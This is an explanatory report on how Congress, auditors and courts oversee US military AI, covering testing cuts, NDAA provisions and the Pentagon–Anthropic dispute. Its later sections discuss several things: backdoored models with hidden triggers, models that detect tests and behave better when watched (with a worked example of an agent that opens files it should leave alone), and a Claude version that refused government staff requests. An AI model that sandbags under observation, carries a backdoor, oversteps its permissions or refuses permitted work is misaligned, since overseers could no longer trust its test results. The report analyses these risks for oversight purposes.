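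The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. On weapons, the title's claim about removing guardrails is premature, because the memorandum demands testing and leaves the old directive in force until Hegseth replaces it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command. But commanders answer only for "these obligations", which are the ones just listed on censorship, bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The memorandum does not specify who answers for a mistaken strike abroad.

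### Fewer people to oversee testing

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the Pentagon office that oversees trials of weapons in realistic conditions. For the loitering drone, the office's staff could ask whether all 299 encounters with lorries took place in the same desert at noon. The office approves test plans for the largest programmes and any others on its oversight list. After weapons are fielded, the directive makes the director responsible for ordering the collection of data from them and for deciding how much retesting some changes need.

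In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, he expected to save $300 million a year and said the changes would make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient. The official aim was to remove duplicated work and functions that the law did not require. This is sensible in principle, because the armed services run many of their own tests and a second layer of staff can slow a programme without making it safer.

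GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to do its job. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025, an average of about 1.4 for each of the original posts and almost six for each of the 30 that Hegseth meant to keep. Actual workloads differed because some posts were administrative and staffing later partly recovered. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with unrecorded faults. The end of one support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

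Staff were also concerned that the armed services might use a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons whichever route a service chooses, but catching a service that skipped them would require someone with enough time to read its test plan.

### The AI office moves down the hierarchy

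The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO, writes the Pentagon's guidance on AI and delivers AI systems, including Maven. It also monitors the AI in autonomous weapons, and the directive makes it responsible for advising the defence secretary on those weapons. A 2021 memo placed the office directly under the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes this as a sign that the Pentagon had given the office's work a higher priority.

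In August 2025, the Pentagon moved the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, one level further from the secretary. Some analysts warned that the change could sideline the office's work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, disagreed in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying that closer ties with the Pentagon's other technology offices had allowed the CDAO to "move much more quickly".

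Mapes may well be right about delivery, but the move is harder to defend as a way of organising oversight. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has made speed his priority for AI. He is also one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons for development, and the office that issues guidance on testing their AI now reports to him. If the office's experts think a favoured project needs another six months of tests, they have to persuade the person most committed to finishing it. Under the earlier arrangement they reported to the deputy secretary, who also wanted results but had to weigh AI against everything else in the department.

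### What the October audit found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026) assessed how the Pentagon was carrying out "Responsible AI", its programme for making AI systems safe, trustworthy and consistent with its ethical principles. The programme is also meant to speed up adoption, on the theory that troops will use systems they trust. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) provides guidance, while the armed services and defence agencies do most of the work. A 2022 plan divided that work into 64 tasks.

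As of February 2026, the CDAO division in charge of the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon had by then counted 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in the division, and officials expected the true number to be higher. This ratio exaggerates the problem, because the division does not supervise every system itself, but even a full staff of ten could not have given each use much attention.

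Records from April 2026 listed 29 of the plan's 64 tasks as unfinished, four years after it appeared, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a set of generative AI tools. Officials in four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter setting its duties or how often it must meet.

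GAO also surveyed ten services, agencies and commands about one AI system each:

| Question about the chosen system | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six yes, four no |
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Do any of its requirements match the department's Responsible AI principles? | Four said that none did |

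An office that does not know whether anyone will monitor its system cannot count on finding out if the system becomes less accurate. Nine of the ten had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, so the weakness may be more in monitoring particular systems than in creating committees. GAO cautioned that ten systems are too few to represent 378. The survey took place in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's AI strategy, and offices may have improved or neglected their checks since.

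Some of the obstacles were practical. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified systems, where much targeting work happens. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data or algorithms behind its suppliers' private models.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. CDAO officials had already told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while restructuring the division, and GAO's report gives no date for carrying out either recommendation. The charter should be easy to write, so filling the vacancies will be the better test of the Pentagon's commitment.

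### A command for autonomous warfare

Project Agincourt, the team creating Hegseth's proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, reports directly to him. The command would be the single headquarters for military drones. Vincent describes a November 30 memo in which the team's leaders planned for the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. They also want "service-like authorities", which would presumably let it buy equipment and shape training as the Army or Navy does.

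A single command could improve oversight. If an Army unit found that a drone's camera confused ambulances with troop carriers, the command could warn Marines using the same camera and order a correction for everyone. Managers of separate programmes can easily miss that their systems share a flaw. A minister or legislator could also question one commander more easily than a dozen programme managers.

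The danger is that the same command would buy the drones, use them and judge how well they worked. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and win the "cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. None of the milestones Vincent reports concerns testing, although the memo is only one page long and could not include much detail. Funding is also growing quickly. Bondar and Mande report that the Pentagon's existing group for autonomous warfare began in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion, some 240 times as much.

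US Special Operations Command is a precedent for a command that both buys weapons and fights. Directive 3000.09 makes its commander, like the heads of the armed services, responsible for testing weapons and certifying operators. The 2023 edition predates the proposal for the new command, so the overdue update should specify who will do this work there. Project Agincourt's leaders plan to discuss its authorities with Congress by December 31, and legislators could ask then who outside the command will see its test results.

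## What can legislatures find out and require?

A legislature is outside the chain of command. Members of Congress cannot order a colonel to switch off her guns, but they decide how much money her service receives, what its officials must tell them, and which uses of AI are legal.

### Money, questions and conditions

Congress controls military spending through appropriations bills, which provide the money, and the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy and recommends amounts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The $2.3 billion the Pentagon wants for Maven and its companion system is about 0.2% of that. Congress could refuse the request, but that would take targeting software away from 50,000 users,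 an extreme response to a late report.

Legislators therefore often threaten something smaller. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that the Senate's draft contains many reporting requirements and limits officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has two sections limiting travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. Another section would hold back funds until the Pentagon reports on its main route for buying software and changes how it uses that route. The threat to limit travel is believable because it takes nothing from the troops.

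Congress can also demand written reports, question officials at hearings, and ask its auditors at GAO to examine records. The value of a hearing depends on the questions members ask. For example, Cameron Stanley's statement on Maven in May left out the system's error rate, but a member who asked for it would have received either a useful number or a refusal on the record. Auditors can check such an answer against the files, but they can only recommend changes. Congress normally has to pass a law or attach a condition to funding to compel a change.

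### Patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes two ways to oversee a government agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of the agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they create rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and they respond to the complaints.

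McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer alarms to patrols. Much of a patrol's time goes to offices that have done nothing wrong, while an alarm alerts legislators to a problem that some voter already cares about. On this view, a Congress that rarely inspects an agency may not be neglecting it.

The argument works less well for military AI. A farmer who loses a subsidy knows it and can call a representative. A family whose house an algorithm has mislabelled usually lives abroad, has no vote in American elections, and cannot find out whether software was involved. The people who could find out hold security clearances and may face prosecution if they tell someone not authorized to hear it.

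Alarms from a war do sometimes reach Congress. After the strike on the school in Minab, the House committee's defence bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), included a section requiring a report on the investigation. But outsiders had a video and satellite images of that strike to study. If a strike mistakenly hit one man in a remote valley, there would probably be no video, and Congress would probably not try to require a report.

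Patrols do not depend on victims coming forward, but they need staff. Suppose committee staff could examine a random sample of 20 of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted by early 2026. If a tenth of these uses were badly supervised, the staff would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. If only one use were dangerous, the chance of picking it would be 5%. Routine inspections are therefore likely to find common weaknesses but miss a single dangerous use, so Congress needs alarms as well.

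The inspectors must also be able to tell a good test plan from a bad one. Congress had its own technology advisers, in the Office of Technology Assessment, until it stopped funding the office in 1995. It now relies mainly on GAO, the Congressional Research Service and small committee staffs. Secrecy makes the shortage of expertise worse, because a staff member who doubts a classified test result cannot show it to a university statistician. Secrecy can also leave even senior members uninformed, as the leaders of the House's defence committees were about AI in the war with Iran.

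Congress can make up for the lack of complainants by requiring the Pentagon to report problems itself. It has been trying this since 2023 through successive defence bills.

### What the law already requires

The main duties come from three successive defence acts, which Basumallik and colleagues describe in detail:

| Act | What the Pentagon must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Brief the defence committees on any change to Directive 3000.09, with reasons | Within 30 days of the change |
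| Fiscal 2025 | Report on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including any that skipped review under a waiver | Yearly, to December 31, 2029 |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Notify the committees of each waiver | Within 30 days of issuing it |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1533 | Create a team to set standards for assessing AI models | Team by June 1, 2026; standards by June 1, 2027; major systems assessed by January 1, 2028 |
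| Fiscal 2026, section 1535 | Create an AI Futures Steering Committee | Committee by April 1, 2026; report by January 31, 2027 |

The duty to brief Congress on changes matters now because the directive's update is overdue. If Hegseth issued a new edition in September without publishing it, the committees should have heard about it by October. Members may therefore know more than the public about whether "appropriate levels of human judgment" is still the standard.

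A notice under section 1061 must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. This requirement is well designed because a definite event triggers the notice and it goes to someone outside the Pentagon. But the notice can still come late, since a weapon that skipped its review could take part in thousands of strikes in 30 days of a campaign like the one in Iran.

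The Pentagon also does not have to send a second notice if a waiver lasts longer than estimated. An "urgent" six-month waiver issued in 2027 could still be in force in 2029, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that the yearly reports might not mention it, because it would date from an earlier year. They suggest two requirements that would add very little work for the Pentagon: an update whenever a waiver passes its estimated end, and regular updates on any waiver without an end date.

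None of these duties apply to software that recommends targets, because they follow the directive, which covers only weapons. Section 1533 is broader. Its team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, must write a standard framework covering performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also base the depth of each assessment on the risk of the system's final use, and the Pentagon must assess every "major" system.

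Congress defined a major system as one with at least 500 users in the department each year, and excluded systems used only for research or testing. Maven qualifies, as would a program that helps 600 clerks format travel claims. A targeting tool used by a single cell of 20 people would not, even if the cell approved a thousand strikes with it. Congress had to set some threshold because nobody can assess every system at once, but the number of users measures how widely the Pentagon has adopted a system, not how much harm a mistake could do. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might be available to very few people, and suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess those. A better definition would also include any system that recommends or carries out attacks, however few people use it.

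Section 1533 does not define other terms, such as "governance structures" and "use case-based risk". Its first compulsory assessments are due about two years after the act passed, while Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release, so the assessors may finish testing a version that units no longer use. President Trump's June memorandum gave officials 120 days to revise purchasing so that the newest models arrive quickly. The team's standards are due eight months after that. It is unclear whether anyone is coordinating the two efforts.

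The steering committee must prepare the Pentagon for artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its report to Congress must contain a policy for evaluating and governing such systems, a forecast of how they will develop, an assessment of what rivals are doing, and a strategy that keeps "appropriate human decision-making". The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who both have many other duties, co-chair the committee. Congress gave them no staff or budget for the task and required only one meeting every three months. On that schedule, even if the committee started on time, it could meet just three or four times before its report is due. It will then have nothing further to deliver in the 11 months before it closes at the end of 2027.

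### Did the Pentagon meet its deadlines?

The public mostly cannot tell whether the Pentagon has complied with the law. As of June 30, 2026, three months after the deadline for creating the steering committee, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed. The Pentagon may well have created it, because the law did not require an announcement to anyone. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Hegseth in March asking for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. There appears to be no public account of the answer.

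Section 1533 is better designed in this respect. It requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of each main milestone, starting with the creation of the team, so the committees should have had a briefing by July 1 at the latest. Whether they did does not seem to be public either. The same goes for an update on security standards for AI suppliers, due on June 16, and a briefing on "sandboxes", isolated networks where staff can try out AI tools safely, due on August 1.

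Officials face no consequences for missing a deadline unless someone notices. Congress could require the Pentagon to publish a list of AI-related reports and briefings, with the date each was due and the date it arrived. The list would reveal no secrets and would help journalists and researchers spot missed deadlines.

### Reports that software helps to write

Hale found that Pentagon officials have used the department's AI tools to write reports to Congress. There is a decent case for this. The Pentagon must send Congress many reports, and legislators seem to consider some of them a waste of time, since the House and Senate bills would both repeal old reporting requirements. A report written with AI may also be more useful than one written without it if it arrives months earlier.

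Congress demands reports partly to make officials find out for themselves what the armed services are doing, so the effect of using software to produce a report depends on which part of the work it does. Suppose an office spends 200 hours on the yearly report on autonomous weapons, 150 of them asking the services what they have fielded and 50 writing up the answers. If a language model does the writing, Congress loses almost nothing. If the model instead assembles the report from documents already on the network, nobody asks the services, and the office may never learn that a unit has been using a weapon without approval.

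AI drafting can also hide how little an office has to report. Such an office used to send a thin report, and an experienced staff member could tell why it was thin. A model can turn the same material into 20 confidently worded pages. Committee staff would then need longer to discover that the pages contain nothing of substance, or would have their own software summarise them. No AI-drafted report is known to have misled Congress, but a small staff would struggle to spot a false claim in polished prose.

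Using AI to write reports could undermine some of the information that Congress requires more than the rest. A model can write a persuasive rationale for any waiver, but a GAO auditor can check any date, name or count it gives against the records. Legislators who want reports to stay useful could ask for less narrative and more facts of that kind, such as which version the testers examined, how many recommendations officers rejected, and who approved the system and when. They could also require a named official to certify the figures and state how the office used AI in preparing them.

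### What the two committees proposed for 2027

The armed services committees of both chambers finished drafts of the next defence act in June 2026. The Senate committee's draft was its first attempt to regulate the military's autonomous weapons and AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

The Senate draft would write many of the rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require that people be able to supervise an autonomous system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and to keep records of the data and logic it used to choose targets. The draft would also make the Pentagon's existing weapons review a legal requirement and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near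 misses.

The rule on targeting records could have helped investigators establish what part, if any, software played in Minab, if it covered systems like Maven as well as drones. Congress would still have to ask for the records.

Near misses may be the most useful part of the repository. A reviewer who rejects a farm trailer that the software flagged as a target prevents an accident and learns something about the software, but at present that lesson may not leave her unit. If ten units each reject a trailer in the same month, each sees only one odd result, while a repository would show a fault in the model. Units will need protection when their reports embarrass them, as with the incident repository that CSET proposed.

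The Senate committee would ban using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This ban is firmer than the national policy Congress declared in the 2025 act, but it would still allow AI to help select nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. The committee would also prohibit using autonomy or AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, though its protections are less specific than those in some other Democratic bills.

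The House committee's draft mostly tells the Pentagon to write the rules itself. The two compare as follows:

| | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Sets requirements in law | Orders the Pentagon to update its policy within a year of enactment |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force | Human command responsibility, with procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force |
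| Planning software | Depends on how widely the Pentagon reads terms such as "artificial intelligence capability" | Named explicitly |
| Waivers of the weapons review | Not addressed, so their future is unclear | Left to the revised policy |

The House draft goes further on planning software. It covers systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including those for operational planning, developing targets and matching weapons to them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said planning used to involve many people with different expertise who could check one another, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan.

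"Materially influence" is broad enough that it could cover a language model that summarises intelligence for a general. This breadth does less harm than it would in the directive's weapons review, because the House would require only guidelines for such systems, not three senior signatures for each. The Pentagon could set few requirements for a summarising tool and many more for one that ranks targets.

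The Senate language grew out of several bills, mostly from Democrats, though the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The main source was a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in June 2026. It would require the defence secretary to sort autonomous weapons and AI capabilities by the level of human judgment needed to limit the danger to troops and civilians. Officials would then have to state what "appropriate" means for a particular kind of system, which the directive has never done.

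The committee also took substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to publish standards for testing the AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. It would also require reports to Congress twice a year. Published standards would help with the shortage of technical staff, because independent engineers could tell a committee whether a benchmark was good without seeing classified results.

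Another section, by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study whether AI is eroding troops' essential skills. It is one of the few proposals that would produce new evidence.

The Senate plan would make the testing office responsible for ensuring that these systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, on top of the 2025 staff cuts. Unless appropriators restore the money, the office's staff would not have time to run the tests. The Arms Control Association's account also mentions no rule on how long a reviewer gets for each target. A major who has only 90 seconds to review a target might therefore satisfy every item on the Senate's list, as long as the major can reject the target and the log is complete.

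### Where the bill stands

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate still had only its committee's text. On December 8, the House Armed Services Committee released a final version of 4,110 pages. The House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). Senators wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a stopgap to fund the government after December 11. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year since 1961 and will probably do so again.

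Some provisions changed during the negotiations. The research and testing part of the December text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), no longer lists the Senate's two limits on travel by Michael's office. It also omits a House pilot programme for technology to prove that a particular person had authorised a "consequential action". Negotiators may have moved any of these provisions elsewhere in the bill. They kept a section on the testing office's deputy directors and added language to it on the availability of the office's annual reports. Smith's account focuses on space and funding and does not cover the rules on autonomous weapons, so the June drafts are best read as proposals that negotiators may have softened or dropped in the final text.

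### Should Congress write the rules?

The first argument for legislation is that a statute is harder to undo than a directive. Hegseth can rewrite Directive 3000.09 on his own authority, but only Congress can repeal a statute, so a rule in law would survive a change of secretary or president. In January, Hegseth also told the department to require that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. What the law forbids matters more when contracts defer to it in this way.

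A statute also makes violations easier to report. An officer who believes her unit has broken a law has a stronger complaint, and a clearer place to take it, than one who thinks her commander has interpreted "appropriate" too loosely. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, gave Small Wars Journal (2026) another reason for a statute, saying that the public and American allies worry the United States could be legally and ethically exposed if an autonomous system killed civilians and no human decision-maker could be identified. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress in October to put firm rules in the 2027 act. Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would go further and make human command responsibility part of the permanent code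 that governs the armed forces.

One argument for leaving the rules to the Pentagon is that Congress usually passes one defence act a year, so a badly drafted limit could bind troops for at least that long, perhaps in the middle of a war. Another is that the Pentagon's engineers know far more than a committee about what a given model can do. William Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports legislative oversight of AI in targeting but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as the tools improve. A requirement that a person check every detection might be wise for one generation of software but harmful for the next if the checkers introduced more errors than they caught.

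The Pentagon was slow to replace the first edition of the directive, which weakens this argument somewhat, because officials left in charge of a rule may not keep it current. Field also reports that legislators worry the Pentagon has not used the flexibility they have already given it.

Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write detailed rules with a sunset clause, so that they expire after a year or two unless renewed, and could let the Pentagon waive some of them when necessary. A sunset clause is less risky in a bill that passes every year than elsewhere, but it suits some rules better than others. Congress could permanently require a manual override, a record of how a weapon chose its targets, and notice to Congress of any waiver, because these requirements do not depend on how good the software is. Designers also need to know from the start whether the first two apply.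 Error rates, test methods and review times do depend on the software, so the Pentagon could set them for each system, provided that it tells the committees what it has chosen and why.

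## What can overseers know about AI models bought from private companies?

Congress can order the Pentagon to report what it knows about an AI system, but the Pentagon often knows less about its most capable models than the companies that sell them do. An army writes the specification for a missile it orders and attends the trials. But when it buys a general-purpose language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, it gets a product that can do thousands of things nobody listed in advance, from summarising a supply report to writing computer code.

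### What the seller knows and what nobody knows

AI companies train these models on enormous collections of text and rarely tell customers exactly what the collections contain. An intelligence officer who asks a model about an enemy's air defences may be unable to tell whether the answer comes from a military journal, an old internet forum or a false report that the enemy planted.

Companies test their models before selling them, so they usually know more than the buyer about how the models fail. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the limits he wanted on Claude came from his company's understanding of the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A buyer that rejects such limits still needs to understand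 what the model can do and how it fails.

A contract can require a seller to share what it knows about a language model, but even the model's engineers cannot list everything it will do, because it learns its behaviour in training. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests the company intended it. A similar refusal could do much more damage in a military headquarters under attack.

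Frequent new versions add to the uncertainty. A Claude model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it. Anthropic improves it by training a new model that replaces it completely. The new model may be worse at the one task a unit depends on, even if it is better at almost everything else.

### What a buyer can demand

A buyer can write at least four demands into a contract:

| Demand | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
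|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The main sources and dates of the training data, the seller's test results and known faults | Which data produced a particular answer |
| The right to run its own tests | How this version performs on the buyer's tasks | How it will handle situations nobody tried |
| Notice of changes | When old test results stop applying | Whether the new version is better for this unit |
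| Logs | What staff asked, what the model answered and which version they used | Why the model gave that answer |

Pentagon staff and the companies that run the Pentagon's cloud computing test each new Claude model before approving it. They use prompts that imitate real work and compare the model's answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, so the Pentagon does not have to rely on the seller for the results. It does need enough skilled testers, and the office in charge of its Responsible AI programme had filled only three of ten posts in February.

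Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude. This protects secrets, but if Claude invents a source in a classified briefing, the company won't find out unless somebody reports it. A contract could give staff a way to describe such failures to the company without revealing the operation.

No document can prove that a model has no hidden faults. Pentagon officials have worried about backdoors, hidden changes that make a model misbehave when a prompt contains a particular trigger. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, testers who tried 10,000 random prompts would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The seller can certify that it knows of no backdoor, which gives the buyer grounds to sue if that was a lie, but a third party might have planted one without the seller's knowledge. A commander can limit the harm from undiscovered faults by restricting which networks and weapons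 the model can reach.

### When a model recognises a test

Buyers' tests have also become a weaker guide to how a model will behave in use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in December 2026 that some models can now detect when someone is testing them. The clues may include an overly tidy scenario or an obviously fake name. A model that detects them may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

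Suppose that in real use an AI agent breaks its instructions in 2% of tasks, by opening files it should leave alone. It recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, so its failure rate in testing is only 0.2%. Passing 299 tests without a failure would normally show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. This agent has about a 55% chance of passing them all, compared with about 0.2% for an agent that has the same fault but recognises no tests. Running thousands more tests would not help, because they would only measure the 0.2% rate more precisely.

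A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way in use, and some systems, such as a program that only marks launchers in images, are very unlikely to recognise one. A good score on translating Farsi is still good evidence that a model can translate Farsi, because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks. But if a model can recognise tests, their results are weaker evidence of its conduct in use, such as whether an agent will stay within its permissions or admit a mistake.

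A commander who receives a test report should therefore ask how closely the tests resembled her unit's work and whether the testers looked for signs that the model had recognised it was being tested. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real tasks from past operations. The commander can also give the model few permissions at first, have staff check a random sample of its actual work, and extend its access only if those checks go well. These checks take longer than reading a report, but they measure how the model behaves in her unit's work.

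### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. At first, the Pentagon did not treat those terms as a danger. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

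The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In his AI strategy of January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Amodei objected to autonomous warfare mainly because, he argued, Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes new kinds of monitoring possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". But the Pentagon said it wanted neither use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in the mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want weapons that operate "without human involvement",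 according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On these accounts, the two sides disagreed more about who had the right to decide how the Pentagon used Claude than about what those uses should be.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them.

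Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the demand. The government then acted quickly:

- **February 27.** About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".
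- **March 3.** Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws.
- **March 5.** The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Under Secretary Emil Michael was still negotiating on March 4, the day after the formal declaration and with the war against Iran under way. He wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

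Michael had also written the four-page risk assessment behind the declaration. He warned that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. He noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked the executive's questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

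### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, citing the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

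Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, two to one, on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes that opinion in detail.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence purchasing law that covers sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 law that covers manipulation of a product by "any person" |
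| Does motive matter? | Yes, and the judge found no reason to expect sabotage | No, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why" |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism, which violates free speech | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Struck down this designation, the federal ban and the contractor boycott | Left the other designation in force |

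The courts disagreed much less about the technology. Anthropic gave Lin evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no rebuttal. Its lawyers stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Their remaining worry was that Anthropic might slip an unwelcome change into a future version.

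The appeals court took that worry seriously. Its majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

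Lin thought the Pentagon's own tests answered this concern, because the government had not shown that the tests would miss a harmful change. That answer is weaker if a model can detect when it is being tested. But this doubt applies to every company that sells language models to the armed forces, so it is a reason to monitor all of them closely and does little to justify excluding one.

Lin also found failures of oversight inside the government. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The purchasing law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical notices to congressional committees on time, but he did not discuss any milder measures in them, so legislators lacked information they needed to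 judge the decision.

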